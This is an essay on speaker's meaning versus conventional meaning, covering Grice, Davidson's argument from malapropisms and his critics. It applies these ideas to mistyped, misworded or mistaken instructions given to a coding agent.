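# Malapropisms, Slips and Misdescriptions in Instructions, and the Humpty Dumpty Problem

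## Intentions, words and the ways they come apart

Philosophers of language distinguish speaker's meaning from conventional meaning. Speaker's meaning is what a person intends to get across with an utterance by having the hearer recognize that intention. Conventional meaning is what the words mean in the shared language, roughly what a good dictionary reports. The two usually coincide, but they differ when people mistype a name, use a word they have misunderstood, or describe a thing as something it is not. For example, a hotel guest who leaves a note asking for "the desert menu" wants a list of desserts, although "desert" means a dry region.

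Such cases interest philosophers because they bear on what determines the content of an utterance. Intentionalists hold that the speaker's intention determines it, while conventionalists hold that the conventions of the language do. The cases also matter in practice, most of all when the utterance is an instruction that someone is about to carry out. The recipient may now be a coding agent, an AI system that edits, runs and deletes the files of a software project in response to requests in ordinary language. Hotel staff who misread the note bring the wrong card, whereas an agent that follows a mistyped file name may delete somebody's work.

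### Grice's account of speaker's meaning

Most modern discussion of speaker's meaning starts from Paul Grice's article *Meaning* (1957), which first sets aside the sense of "mean" in which spots mean measles. If the spots mean measles in that sense, the patient has measles. In a second sense, three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor rang them by mistake on a half-empty bus. Grice called this second sense nonnatural meaning, and it is the sense that applies to language.

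He reached his definition by trying simpler ones and finding counterexamples. One of these simpler definitions was that to mean something is to act with the intention of producing a belief in an audience. A man who drops B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect B has that intention, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief. The Open University's *Language and thought*, a free course that works through the article, adds a vocal example. A prankster hides in a bedroom cupboard and makes Russian-sounding noises, which mean nothing in any language, so that the owner will think the ghost of a former Russian occupant haunts the house.

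These cases lack openness, so Grice added that the speaker must intend the audience to recognize the intention. That condition is still too weak. Suppose Grice shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, and makes no secret of what he wants Mr X to conclude. The photograph would have had the same effect if Grice had left it in the room by accident, so the effect doesn't depend on his intention. But Mr X learns something from a drawing of the same scene only if he takes Grice to be informing him rather than doodling. Grice concluded that recognizing the intention must help produce the effect. To mean something by an utterance is therefore to intend it to have some effect on an audience, and to intend that effect to come about through the audience's recognition of that same intention.

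Grice carried the account over to requests with examples of his own. He wants a greedy visitor to leave his room, and throws a pound note out of the window. The visitor goes after it, but Grice has not asked him to go, because the trick works whether or not the visitor sees what Grice is up to. Had he pointed to the door, that would have been a request. In the same way a policeman can stop a car by standing in its path or by waving, and only the wave means anything. For an instruction the account comes to this. A speaker asks a hearer to do something by uttering certain words when the speaker intends

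- that the hearer do it;
- that the hearer recognize that the speaker intends this; and
- that the hearer do it at least partly because of that recognition.

"Partly" allows for the hearer having other reasons. A colleague who fixes a bug on request may also have been tired of it.

Grice added two conditions that matter for instructions. First, the intended effect must be within the audience's control. If someone blushed whenever Grice grunted in a special way, the grunt would not mean anything, because recognizing his intention would cause the blush without giving a reason for it. Second, only the speaker's primary intention is part of the meaning. When a user asks for a log file to be deleted in order to free disk space, the deletion is part of what the user meant, but freeing the space is a further aim that is not.

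A speaker's further aims are still good evidence of what they mean. In Grice's example, a man calls for a "pump" at a fire, and nobody brings him a bicycle pump, because everybody can see what he is trying to do.

All three intentions belong to the speaker, so a person who types a request to a coding agent can have them whether or not software recognizes intentions the way people do.

Later in his account, Grice suggested, as a first shot, that a sign's conventional meaning is a matter of what people in general intend to bring about by using it. What a speaker means by it on a particular occasion "may well diverge from the standard meaning of the sign". He was sympathetic to the view that occasion meaning is the more basic notion, though he admitted that this was controversial. He thought hearers presume that a speaker intends what the words normally convey, and need a good reason to think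 otherwise, such as that the speaker "never knew or had forgotten the general usage". On this view, a word's dictionary meaning is strong evidence of what a speaker meant, but other evidence can outweigh it.

### Mrs Malaprop and Humpty Dumpty

Mrs Malaprop, a comic character in Richard Brinsley Sheridan's play *The Rivals* (1775), is a stock example of a speaker who uses the wrong words for what she means. Her name comes from the French *mal à propos*, "out of place". She calls her niece "as headstrong as an allegory on the banks of the Nile", meaning "alligator", and a polite young man "the very pine-apple of politeness", meaning "pinnacle". She also prides herself on "a nice derangement of epitaphs", meaning "a nice arrangement of epithets". Donald Davidson borrowed that phrase as the title of a 1986 paper, in which he argued that a speaker's intention can prevail over the standard meaning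 of the words. Mrs Malaprop chooses her words with confidence and would choose them again. Audiences laugh because they can tell what she is trying to say, because the right word sounds like the wrong one and nothing else would make sense in its place.

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that a year has 364 days for un-birthday presents and only one for birthday presents, then says, "There's glory for you!" Alice does not know what he means by "glory". He replies that of course she doesn't, until he tells her, and that he meant "there's a nice knock-down argument for you!" Alice objects that the word does not mean that. He answers that when he uses a word, it means "just what I choose it to mean—neither more nor ...". Alice doubts whether anyone can make words mean so many different things, and he replies that the only question is who is to be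 master. He then uses "impenetrability" to mean that they have had enough of the subject and that Alice might as well say what she intends to do next.

Mrs Malaprop and Humpty Dumpty both use a word for something it does not conventionally mean, and each has a definite meaning in mind. Mrs Malaprop assumes people will understand her, and they do, whereas Humpty Dumpty knows that Alice cannot understand him and tells her so with some satisfaction.

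The Humpty Dumpty objection is that if intention fixes meaning, a speaker can mean anything by any word. The Open University course presents Humpty Dumpty's view as a crude version of the approach that Grice refined, and raises the question of whether the refinement is an improvement or only hides the same misconceptions under more complexity. The usual reply to the objection is that a communicative intention must be one the speaker can expect the hearer to recognize.

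### Three places for an error

A speaker can go wrong in several ways between wanting something and putting it into words, and a hearer who wants to repair the result needs to know which one occurred. In a slip, the speaker chooses the right words but says or types others. A malapropism is the use of a wrong expression in place of the right one, usually one that sounds similar, and when the error is lasting, it comes from a false belief about a word. A misdescription comes from a false belief about the thing described. Suppose somebody says "ask the doctor by the window", and the woman by the window is a vet. The speaker said the words as planned and knows what "doctor" means, but is wrong about the woman. Keith Donnellan made such false descriptions a central topic in the theory of reference.

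Two examples from a footnote to J. L. Austin's essay "A Plea for Excuses", in *Philosophical Papers* (1961), help to classify these errors. You and a neighbour graze your donkeys in the same field, and you decide to shoot yours. In the first case, you aim, fire, and find that you have killed the neighbour's donkey. In the second, you aim at your own donkey, but the animals move as you fire and you hit the neighbour's. Austin asks in which case you should apologize for an accident and in which for a mistake, and expects the reader to recognize the difference.

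Elmar Unnsteinsson (2017), in *A Gricean theory of malaprops*, spells out a distinction Austin may have had in mind between mistakes and accidents. A person shoots the wrong donkey by mistake if they take it for the right one, and by accident if they aim at the right one but hit the other.

A slip is like an accident, since the person intends the right word but produces another, while a misdescription is like a mistake. Austin also divided action into stages, which separate slips from misdescriptions in the same way. Clumsiness and inattention cause failures at the executive stage, "the stage where we muff it". Other failures come earlier, in gathering the facts, in planning, or in what he called appreciation of the situation, where a person has the facts but sees them wrongly. A false description can come from a failure to gather the facts or to appreciate them. A programmer may call a function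 unused because they never learned that a nightly job runs it, or because they know about the job but don't think of it as use.

Austin's vocabulary needs some adjustment when applied to typing. He remarked that a wrong spelling may be a slip but is hardly an accident, because spelling follows rules and we expect people to get it absolutely right. "Slip" is therefore the better word for a typing error. We can still classify typing errors as he classified the donkey cases, by the point at which the action failed.

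Malapropisms are harder to place, because the name covers several things. Unnsteinsson defines a malapropism roughly as an utterance in which a different expression, similar in pronunciation, replaces the one the speaker was aiming at, and he distinguishes three sorts:

- Incidental. In a speech during the 2004 presidential campaign John Kerry said "wasabi", the name of the condiment, when he meant "Wahhabi", the name of a fundamentalist Muslim sect. He knew both words, and the wrong one came out.
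- Persistent. The philosopher Marga Reimer had a colleague who regularly said "obtuse" when he meant "abstruse".
- Intentional. A speaker says "baffle of wits" for "battle of wits" to be funny. This speaker has made no error.

Kerry's "wasabi" is both a malapropism and a slip. The case of Reimer's colleague is disputed. Unnsteinsson classes the colleague's malapropism as an accident too. He thinks the colleague was always aiming at "abstruse" and mispronounced it each time, much as an Icelandic speaker may say "vine" for "wine" and need several corrections before getting it right. He describes a continuum from personal variation in speech, through persistent errors, to the single slip.

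That description fits the learner with the troublesome consonant, who tries for a particular sound and misses it. It fits the colleague less well. If he would also have written "obtuse" without hesitation, he said the word he intended but was wrong about its meaning. On the donkey pattern that is a mistake, and the hearer has to treat an error of this kind as a false belief about the word.

One can often tell which error occurred by showing speakers their words and seeing how they respond. Kerry would correct himself at once on hearing the recording, because he already knew the right word. Reimer's colleague would hear nothing wrong with "obtuse" until somebody explained that it means slow-witted or blunt, and that the word for writing that is hard to understand is "abstruse". Reimer, whom Unnsteinsson quotes, expects such a speaker then to agree that what he said differed from what he intended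 to say. She takes this as support for conventionalism, but Unnsteinsson thinks an intentionalist can explain it equally well. Their disagreement doesn't affect the test, which depends only on whether the speaker needed to be taught about the word.

Someone who asks for "the doctor by the window", when the woman there is a vet, would stand by those words even after hearing them again and looking up "doctor". The speaker would find the mistake only by learning that she is a vet. Learning this may also remove the reason for the request, whereas correcting a slip or a malapropism normally leaves the request as it was. If the speaker only wanted to know the time, the vet will still do, but if somebody has fainted, she may not be good enough.

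The test works only if the speaker is present and candid, and Austin noted that people making excuses will say almost anything, because they are flustered or anxious to escape blame. A hearer who has only the words must guess how the speaker would answer. Unnsteinsson repeats an example from the philosopher Karen Green, whose young son wrote in a school project that Hitler was the leader of the "nasty party". The sentence alone doesn't show whether the boy garbled "Nazi" or was stating a true belief about the party's character.

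### How often typed text contains errors

Slips are the easiest of these errors to count. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked 168,960 volunteers to copy fifteen English sentences each on a web page, quickly and accurately. The volunteers made about 2.3 corrections per sentence but still left an average of 1.17% of characters wrong, and nine in ten left under 2.66%. At the average rate, a request of a hundred characters would contain about one wrong character. In a sample of 783 typists, hitting a wrong letter was about twice as common as leaving one out or adding one.

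The volunteers had chosen to take a typing test, and most had taken a typing course, so the general public may well do worse. Copying text also differs from writing a request, where there is no original to check against but nobody is timing the writer. The rate is higher on phones. Palin, Feit and colleagues found an uncorrected error rate of 2.3% among 37,370 volunteers in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*

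Figures for real messages to AI systems are rougher, but they support the same conclusion. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model GPT-4 flagged more than 40% of 500 inputs from real chatbot conversations for typing errors, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content. That total does not separate out typing errors. *PromptSet* (Pister, Paul and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about one in eight of the prompts collected from open-source Python programs contained a typo, even though such prompts stay in the code and are run repeatedly.

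Developers who test assistants on simulated users may see fewer grammatical errors than real users make. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a grammar checker on real users' messages and on messages language models wrote while playing the same users. Real users' error rate was at least three times that of GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3, but the newer GPT-5.2 came much closer to it.

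These studies give no comparable count of lasting malapropisms or misdescriptions. A copying test could not provide one, because volunteers who copy a sentence are not choosing words or describing anything themselves. A spelling checker misses every wrong word that is spelled correctly.

### Five instructions to a coding agent

Five instructions will serve as test cases for the arguments that follow. In each, a user types a request to a coding agent about the same software project, and the agent has permission to edit and delete files. The literal reading takes the instruction as written, while a corrected reading repairs a supposed error in it.

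| | Instruction | What the user intends | Facts of the project | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Fix the bug in utlis.py" | Fix the bug in utils.py | Only utils.py exists | Slip that yields no real name |
| 2 | "Delete report_2024.csv" | Delete report_2025.csv | Both files exist | Slip that yields another real name |
| 3 | "Add authorization" | Add a check of who the user is | The term for that is "authentication" | Persistent malapropism |
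| 4 | "Delete load_legacy, the unused function" | Delete load_legacy, believing that nothing uses it | The function is in use | Misdescription |
| 5 | "Clean up the folder" | Delete the invoices | The user has given no clue to this | Humpty Dumpty case |

In the first instruction, the user accidentally swapped two letters in the file's name. No file has the name as typed, so an agent that takes the instruction literally has nothing to work on and can tell that something went wrong.

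The second is the same sort of slip with a worse result. The user hit 4 instead of the neighbouring 5 and typed the name of a real file. This makes it an incidental malapropism, like Kerry's "wasabi", which was a real word. An agent can follow the instruction literally and delete the wrong report without hitting an error. Dhakal and colleagues used a common measure of typing errors that counts the single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. By that measure, "utlis.py" is two changes from the intended name, because swapping two letters takes two changes. "report_2024.csv" is only one change away, and a reader is more likely to miss it.

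"Authorization" and "authentication" are standard terms in computer security that often appear together. Authentication establishes who a user is, for example with a password. Authorization determines what that user may do, such as read a file but not change it. The user who wrote the third instruction confused the two, typed the word they had in mind, and would see nothing wrong on rereading it. Taken literally, the instruction again describes a sensible task that many projects need.

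In the fourth case, the user typed the intended words and knows what "unused" means. The name "load_legacy" also makes clear which function they mean, even though the description doesn't fit it. The user falsely believes that the function is unused, when another part of the program calls it, and that belief is very probably why they want it deleted. An agent could delete the right function, as asked, and break the program.

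The fifth instruction contains none of these three kinds of error. The user wrote the words they meant to write, knows how other people use "clean up", and is not mistaken about the folder. But they have decided that this time the phrase means deleting the invoices. Nothing earlier in the conversation, in the folder or in the project's history indicates that they mean the invoices. Tidying a folder can involve deleting something, so this private meaning is closer to the words than "a knock-down argument" is to "glory". Even so, a colleague who could see the same message and folder would have no way to discover that meaning.

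## Davidson's argument from malapropisms

Davidson (1986), in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, begins with Goodman Ace, a writer of radio comedies who often talked the way he wrote, with lines such as "We're all cremated equal" and "Familiarity breeds attempt". Davidson quotes a magazine profile of Ace that imitates the habit with phrases such as "this pinochle of success". Readers understand these phrases without trouble. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had doubted that he had ever witnessed anything like a person shouting "Water!" to warn of a fire, believing that the hearers would expect "Water!" to have the normal meaning of "Fire!". Davidson thought that such things happen all the time.

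His explanation of how hearers manage also fits Mrs Malaprop's audiences, who can tell that the standard reading would be absurd and to whom the similar sound suggests the right word. But similar sound is not essential, and the speaker need not use a real word, since most of Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem about the Jabberwock is intelligible on first hearing. Nor does it matter who has made the mistake. Davidson had believed that "malaprop" was only a character's name, so he thought the profile's writer was wrong to use it as a common noun. Davidson was the one who was wrong, but he had understood the writer anyway.

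Davidson was interested in what malapropisms imply about literal meaning. He insisted on a distinction between what a speaker means and what the speaker's words mean, and malapropisms threaten this distinction because the intended meaning seems to replace the standard one. He therefore separated literal meaning from conventional meaning. Lepore and Ludwig, in *The Reality of Language*, show with an example why both distinctions are useful. Somebody who has just heard Mrs Malaprop remarks, "And that's a nice derangement of words." On this occasion the words literally mean that it is a nice arrangement of words. The speaker is being ironic and means that it is not, and neither meaning comes from a dictionary.

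### First meaning

Davidson found the term "literal meaning" too loaded with other people's theories, so he used "first meaning" for what a speaker's words literally mean on a particular occasion. Roughly, first meaning comes first in the order of interpretation. Shakespeare compares his patron to "the spring and foison of the year", and nobody can explain the image without knowing that "foison" meant harvest. But readers sometimes work in the other direction. The same sonnet pairs Helen's beauty with "Grecian tires", and a reader may guess at the picture before working out that "tires" means attire. Davidson therefore looked for a better definition based on the speaker's intentions.

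People do one thing in order to do another, so the intentions behind an utterance usually form a chain from means to ends. In Davidson's example, the philosopher Diogenes says to Alexander the Great, "I would have you stand from between me and the sun". He utters these words

1. in order that Alexander will interpret them as true if and only if Diogenes wants him to stop blocking the sunlight;
2. in order to get Alexander to move; and
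3. in order to leave a good anecdote to posterity.

Some of these intentions work through the hearer's recognition of them, as Grice described. Diogenes needs Alexander to recognize how he wants his words interpreted, and that he is asking him to move. He doesn't need anyone to recognize his hopes for the anecdote. The first meaning is the content of the earliest such recognition-dependent intention in the chain, which here is the one in step 1.

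Talmage (1996), in *Davidson and Humpty Dumpty*, applies the definition to Mrs Malaprop. Mrs Malaprop's earliest intention of this kind is presumably that her hearer will take her words as true if and only if this is a nice arrangement of epithets. That is therefore the first meaning of her words, although their conventional meaning is about epitaphs. Diogenes used his words in the ordinary way, so their first and conventional meanings coincide.

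We can ask what would count as carrying out an instruction such as "Add authorization", even though it is neither true nor false. The user who confused authorization with authentication intends the agent to understand that adding a check of who each user is would fulfil the request. This intended reading is the request's first meaning, whatever the user hopes to achieve with the check.

### Systematic, shared and prepared

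First meaning is not peculiar to language, because a policeman's wave has one too. What distinguishes language, on the usual view, is that speaker and hearer have a system in common. Davidson divided this view into three principles:

1. *First meaning is systematic.* Competent speakers and hearers interpret an utterance on the basis of the meanings of its words and the way it combines them.
2. *First meanings are shared.* To communicate successfully and regularly, speaker and hearer must have the same systematic method of interpretation.
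3. *First meanings are prepared.* Learned conventions or regularities govern them, and people learn the method before the occasions on which they use it.

The first principle explains how people understand new sentences. Someone who knows a finite number of words and ways to combine them can keep combining the results without limit. Davidson modelled this ability with a recursive theory of truth, a finite set of axioms that together specify the conditions under which any sentence is true. One such axiom is that a sentence formed by joining two others with "and" is true only if both are true. He thought that an adequate description of what hearers can do requires such a theory, but he did not suppose that hearers know one.

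The second principle requires speaker and hearer to share an understanding of each other's words, but it doesn't require them to speak alike. Lepore and Ludwig point out that two people can understand each other perfectly even if one speaks Mandarin and the other French.

Davidson knew that other features of language cause difficulties for these principles. Many words are ambiguous, and "They got married and had a child" suggests an order of events that "and" does not state. But the principles still cover the words and constructions in those cases. A malapropism introduces an expression the hearer has not learned, or a familiar one whose learned meanings don't fit. Davidson grouped malapropisms with slips of the tongue, garbled sentences and words new to the hearer, and conceded that these threatened his own descriptions of linguistic competence.

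### Prior and passing theories

Davidson described such cases by distinguishing a prior theory from a passing theory. A hearer's prior theory is how the hearer is prepared in advance to interpret the speaker, and the hearer's passing theory is how the hearer does interpret the utterance. A speaker's prior theory is what the speaker believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and the speaker's passing theory is the one the speaker intends the hearer to use.

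The table shows what each theory assigns to the troublesome word in three cases, supposing that the hearer understands.

| | Ace: "We're all **cremated** equal" | Mrs Malaprop: "a nice derangement of **epitaphs**" | User: "Add **authorization**" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearer's prior theory | Burned to ashes | Inscriptions on tombs | Deciding what a user may do |
| Speaker's prior theory | Burned to ashes | Descriptive words | Establishing who a user is |
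| Speaker's passing theory | Created | Descriptive words | Establishing who a user is |
| Hearer's passing theory | Created | Descriptive words | Establishing who a user is |

Ace knows his audience is not prepared for what he is about to do, and relies on them to adjust. Mrs Malaprop and the user think no adjustment is necessary, because they believe everyone uses the word as they do. Davidson calls what such speakers achieve "getting away with it". They expect the hearer to interpret them as they intend, and the hearer does, despite having no correct theory in advance. Humpty Dumpty, who expects Alice not to understand him, doesn't get away with it.

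A prior theory draws on whatever the hearer already knows about the speaker, including character, dress, role and earlier remarks, and not just on a dictionary. A hearer therefore has different prior theories for different people. When we order a cup of coffee from a stranger, we may know so little about each other that we both fall back on standard usage. Pietroski (1994) observes in *A Defense of Derangement* that somebody who knows Mrs Malaprop may come to expect "epitaph" to mean epithet when she says it but not when others do. Similarly, if our user had written earlier in the conversation about "the authorization screen, where people type their passwords", an agent that took this into account would already be prepared for the user's private sense of "authorization" when the instruction arrived.

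### Why one wrong word needs a whole theory

Davidson speaks of a "theory" even when the hearer has only one word to reinterpret. His reason is that when one word takes over the role of another, even temporarily, the passing theory must carry "the entire burden" of that role, including its logical relations to other words and sentences. If Mrs Malaprop means epithets by "epitaphs", then her sentence "Some epitaphs are insulting" implies that some descriptive words are insulting, and implies nothing about tombs. She could also use the word in any number of other sentences, with "not", "unless" or "everyone who". No finite list of corrected sentences would cover them all, so the hearer's understanding requires a recursive theory, even if Mrs Malaprop makes the mistake only once.

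Two words are swapped in the sentence where Davidson explains this. As printed, the sentence has the hearer give "epithet" the powers that "epitaph" has for other people, but Davidson must have meant the reverse. Simpson (2003), in *Interpretation and Skill*, restates the point with the words the right way round and doesn't mention the change.

The same thing happens in a long instruction. Suppose the user who confused the two security terms had written:

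> Add authorization to the site. Send anyone who fails authorization back to the front page. Store whatever authorization needs in the users table, and write a test for failed authorization. The help pages don't need authorization.

An agent that reads "authorization" as "authentication" has to revise every sentence:

| Part of the request | Literal reading | Corrected reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Add authorization" | Add rules about what each user may do | Add a check of who each user is |
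| "anyone who fails authorization" | A known user who tries something forbidden | A visitor who gives the wrong password |
| "whatever authorization needs" | Each user's role or permissions | A protected form of each user's password |
| "a test for failed authorization" | Log in as an ordinary user and try to delete someone else's file | Try to log in with a wrong password |
| "The help pages don't need authorization" | No rules limit what users may do there | Visitors can read them without logging in |

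An agent that corrected only the opening sentence would build a login page and then test permissions that nobody had asked for. The correction also changes what the request implies. If the user adds that only people who have passed authorization can open invoices, then under the corrected reading, anyone with a valid password can open them, while under the literal reading some of those people could still be refused.

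However, replacing the word throughout is not always right. If the request ended "Follow the chapter called Authorization in the manual", the word would be the name of a chapter. The user may have read that chapter and want what it describes, or may have assumed from its title that it covers passwords. An agent would need to look at the manual, and perhaps ask the user. Even a correct reading of the whole request may not apply to the user's next message. Stroud (1998) notes in *The Theory of Meaning and the Practice of Communication* that a passing theory has no predictive power, because a speaker may mean something completely different by the same words next time.

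### The argument against learned conventions

With these terms, we can set out Davidson's argument in steps:

1. The hearer understands the malapropism.
2. A hearer fully understands an utterance only if speaker and hearer share a passing theory.
3. Speaker and hearer did not learn that passing theory in advance.
4. What they did learn in advance, and bring to the conversation in their prior theories, need not be shared.
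5. Therefore what speaker and hearer must share is not something they learned in advance, and the third principle is false.

Goodman Ace's talk supports premise 1. Listeners understand him easily and quickly, as they do people who make such substitutions unintentionally, like the television character Archie Bunker, who wanted a few laughs "to break up the monogamy".

Premise 2 follows almost directly from the definitions. The speaker's passing theory is how the speaker intends to be interpreted, the hearer's is how the hearer actually interprets the speaker, and understanding is complete when the two coincide. Davidson allowed that understanding comes in degrees but did not think this affected the argument.

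Davidson supported premise 3 with proper names as well as malapropisms. In a small, isolated group everyone might know all the names in use, but the next nickname, visitor or birth would put their theories out of date. Giving a name the meaning of some description doesn't solve this, because the hearer still has to learn which description goes with the new name. Names are useful evidence because a hearer can meet an unfamiliar one without anybody having made an error. A programmer who joins a project and reads about "load_legacy" has to learn a new name in this way, since no dictionary or English course could have told them which function it refers to.

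Mrs Malaprop supports premise 3 in a different way. According to Pietroski, the crucial point is that the hearer must adjust a theory in light of the very utterance they are trying to interpret. The surroundings alone would not have prompted anyone to take "epitaphs" to mean epithets, so a hearer meeting her for the first time could not have made the adjustment before she spoke.

Mrs Malaprop's case is also Davidson's evidence for premise 4. She believes that her hearers are prepared to take "epitaphs" as she does, but they expect it to mean inscriptions on tombs. They understand her anyway, so communication can succeed without shared prior theories. Ace's case suggests that a shared prior theory may not be enough either. He and his listeners agree about what "cremated" normally means, but he wants them to settle on a different meaning.

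A defender of the third principle might look for something more general that people share in advance, such as a basic grammar with a skeleton vocabulary. Davidson replied that a framework general enough for everyone to share would not tell a hearer what particular words mean when a particular speaker uses them, and that people's frameworks may also differ. He cited research by Haber, reported by the linguist James McCawley, in which speakers who seemed to have the same dialect turned out to have different rules for forming plurals of unfamiliar words. Davidson acknowledged that others disputed these results but said his point did not depend on them.

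The argument assumes that Mrs Malaprop's words literally mean a nice arrangement of epithets. The third principle concerns first meaning, so it could survive if the first meaning of her words were still about epitaphs and her hearers merely worked out that she had meant to say something else. Pietroski accepts Davidson's assumption, but some critics reject it.

### No strict rules for reaching a passing theory

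One could also try to save the third principle by adding rules, learned in advance, for getting from a prior theory to a passing one. The whole process would then still rest on something learned. Davidson replied that there are no such rules "in any strict sense", only "rough maxims and methodological generalities". Hearers arrive at a passing theory by "wit, luck, and wisdom". They start from their own vocabulary and grammar, and they use what they know about how people get their points across and which departures from the dictionary are most likely.

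The instructions to the coding agent show how a sensible rule can fail. Suppose an agent follows the rule "If no file has the name given, use the file with the closest name." The rule handles "Fix the bug in utlis.py" correctly. But if the user writes "Put the tests in utils_test.py" and wants a new file, the agent will put the tests in utils.py. A programmer could add an exception for new files, but the rule still wouldn't catch the error in "Delete report_2024.csv" if the user meant a different file and report_2024.csv exists. The agent could detect that error only from other evidence, such as an earlier message in which the user said that the 2025 report was out of date.

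Pietroski argues more generally that another unusual utterance can always override a proposed rule, and that nobody can specify all such utterances in advance. Beforehand, hearers have only their prior theories and general intelligence, and he sees no hope of a recursive theory of general intelligence. Davidson accepted that his view leaves no line between knowledge of a language and "knowing our way around in the world generally". To see that the user wants a password check, an agent has to know something about websites as well as about English.

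Davidson's claim leaves room for rules of thumb that work nearly every time, and Pietroski stresses that doubting whether a complete theory is possible doesn't imply that there is nothing interesting to say. In Stroud's version, no set of procedures could be "guaranteed to churn out the right answer each time". Davidson went further when he compared interpretation to devising scientific theories for new data, and saw no more chance of "regularizing, or teaching" interpretation than of doing so for theory-making. That now looks too strong, because statistical models can learn from examples to recover intended words, though without a guarantee of being right.

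### "No such thing as a language"

Davidson concluded that "there is no such thing as a language". Stroud remarks that Davidson was writing in English, and that some people stopped reading at that point. They missed the rest of the sentence, which limits the claim to the case where a language is "anything like what many philosophers and linguists have supposed". Simpson quotes a later paper in which Davidson described this supposed language as "a precise and specifiable set of syntactic and semantic rules".

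Pietroski spells out what the qualified conclusion denies. According to him, Davidson holds that nothing meets all three of these conditions:

- a finite recursive theory can describe it;
- people communicate successfully because they share it; and
- conventions that they learned before communicating govern it.

A passing theory does not meet the last condition. Prior theories may contain much convention, but sharing them is not what makes communication succeed.

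Without the qualification, Davidson would have undermined his own work. He had long argued that philosophers should explain meaning by constructing theories of truth for natural languages. Dorit Bar-On and Mark Risjord objected that if there are no languages, such theories have no subject. Pietroski replies that they ignored the qualification. Stroud likewise sees no reason for Davidson to deny that English speakers share conventions, such as adding "s" to form most plurals or using "bed" for something to sleep on. He takes Davidson to reject the idea that people understand one another simply by applying such conventions to the words they hear.

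Stroud thinks this is true even when nobody misuses a word. A theory of English can give the meaning of a sentence, but it doesn't settle whether a speaker is using the sentence with that meaning on a given occasion. Lepore and Ludwig partly agree. They think hearers often need no unusual interpretation, but must have some reason to believe that the speaker is following common usage if they are to be justified in taking the words at face value. An agent that deletes report_2024.csv as instructed relies on such a belief, that the user typed the intended name. The belief is usually true, and nobody notices the agent relying on it.

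Lepore and Ludwig doubt that anyone ever held the view of language that Davidson attacked. They suggest stating his thesis more plainly, as the claim that knowing the public language is neither sufficient nor necessary for communication. Malapropisms are strong evidence that it is not sufficient, since a hearer who knew only the conventional meanings would misunderstand Mrs Malaprop. They are much weaker evidence that it is unnecessary, because her hearers use the conventional meaning of "epitaphs" to notice the mistake and their knowledge of the word "epithets" to correct it.

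Davidson called knowledge of conventions a crutch that "we cannot in practice afford to do without", though he thought that in theory we could have managed without it. Lepore and Ludwig imagine two gods who each know exactly how the other is disposed to use words, and so could converse without relying on past usage. Humans can learn a person's dispositions only by observing that person over time or by knowing how people in the same community speak.

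## Whether mistaken words change their meaning

Davidson assumed that when Mrs Malaprop spoke of "a nice derangement of epitaphs", her words meant a nice arrangement of epithets. His critics agree that she meant this and that people understand her, but they deny that "epitaphs" changed its meaning, even for that one occasion. If they are right, Davidson's argument against learned conventions fails. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whose 1986 reply Lepore and Ludwig quote, called the occurrence of such cases "incontrovertible", but asked how studying them could lead to the conclusion that there is no such thing as a language.

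### Word meaning and speaker's meaning

Philosophers already distinguished what words mean from what speakers mean by them, and this distinction seems to cover malapropisms. Green (2001), in *Davidson's derangement*, argues that Davidson could have used it to explain them, as he did with metaphors. Davidson held that the words in a metaphor keep their ordinary meanings and need no second, metaphorical ones. Someone who calls a film's plot flat relies on the ordinary meaning of "flat" to make the audience see the plot as something with an even surface. In the same way, "epitaphs" can still mean inscriptions on tombs when Mrs Malaprop uses it to talk about descriptive words.

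Unlike with a malapropism, however, the hearer of a metaphor needs the word's ordinary meaning to understand the speaker's point. When Mrs Malaprop says "allegory" and means an alligator, the meaning of "allegory" may help the hearer notice the mistake, but it adds nothing to what she is telling them. Zvolenszky argues in *Inferring Content* (2015) that it becomes "wholly irrelevant". Zvolenszky was arguing against a different theory, on which hearers interpret metaphors by the same steps as loose talk such as "Holland is flat". There, the hearer starts from the strict meaning of "flat" and relaxes it until it fits the Dutch landscape, but a hearer could not get from "allegory" to an alligator this way.

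Green's proposal can accommodate this difference, because it requires only that word meaning and speaker's meaning can differ, and they may differ in more than one way. But the hearer needs two steps to understand Mrs Malaprop's remark about her headstrong niece, first from "allegory" to alligators, and then from alligators to the niece's stubbornness. Davidson called the result of the first step the first meaning of her words. Green can call it part of what the speaker meant. Lepore and Ludwig think that reserving "literal meaning" for what dictionaries report would be "a verbal quibble", since everybody would still need to distinguish the two steps.

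Marga Reimer, whose colleague said "obtuse" for "abstruse", argues for the conventionalist view. According to Unnsteinsson, who discusses her 2004 paper at length, she holds that the colleague asserted that somebody's writing was obtuse but meant that it was abstruse. She wants philosophers to base their notion of saying on the everyday one, which lets people admit without contradiction that they don't always mean what they say. She also holds that English speakers tacitly agree to have their utterances interpreted by the language's conventions, much as players accept the rules of a game. A chess player who puts a rook on the wrong square by mistake has still moved it there.

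Unnsteinsson replies that intentionalists can restate the everyday description without losing anything. A speaker who slips utters a sentence that people could have used, with other intentions, to say what the speaker didn't mean to say. So when the colleague concedes that he said "obtuse", he may be admitting only that he uttered the word, not that he called anyone's writing stupid.

Dummett's objection is more fundamental, because he thought that explanations of how people communicate should start with a common language. Lassiter (2008), in *Externalism, Variation, and Accommodation*, explains that for Dummett a language exists independently of its speakers, which is why a speaker can be wrong about a word. Lassiter thinks that people who locate language in the individual cannot convincingly explain such errors, or why speakers often acknowledge them when corrected.

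*A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* describes this kind of error as being wrong about what a good dictionary would say. Davidson had made such a mistake himself with the word "malaprop", and he did not find it mysterious. On this view, Reimer's colleague was also wrong about what the dictionary would say, and he would accept correction because he wants to use words as other people do. He could still have meant something different by the word until then.

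Dummett also gave intention a role, later writing that what a speaker says depends on the conventional meanings of the words in the language the speaker intends to speak. An English speaker who offers somebody a "gift" isn't offering poison, although *Gift* means poison in German. For Dummett, then, intention determines only which language's conventions apply, whereas Davidson thought it also helped determine what individual words mean.

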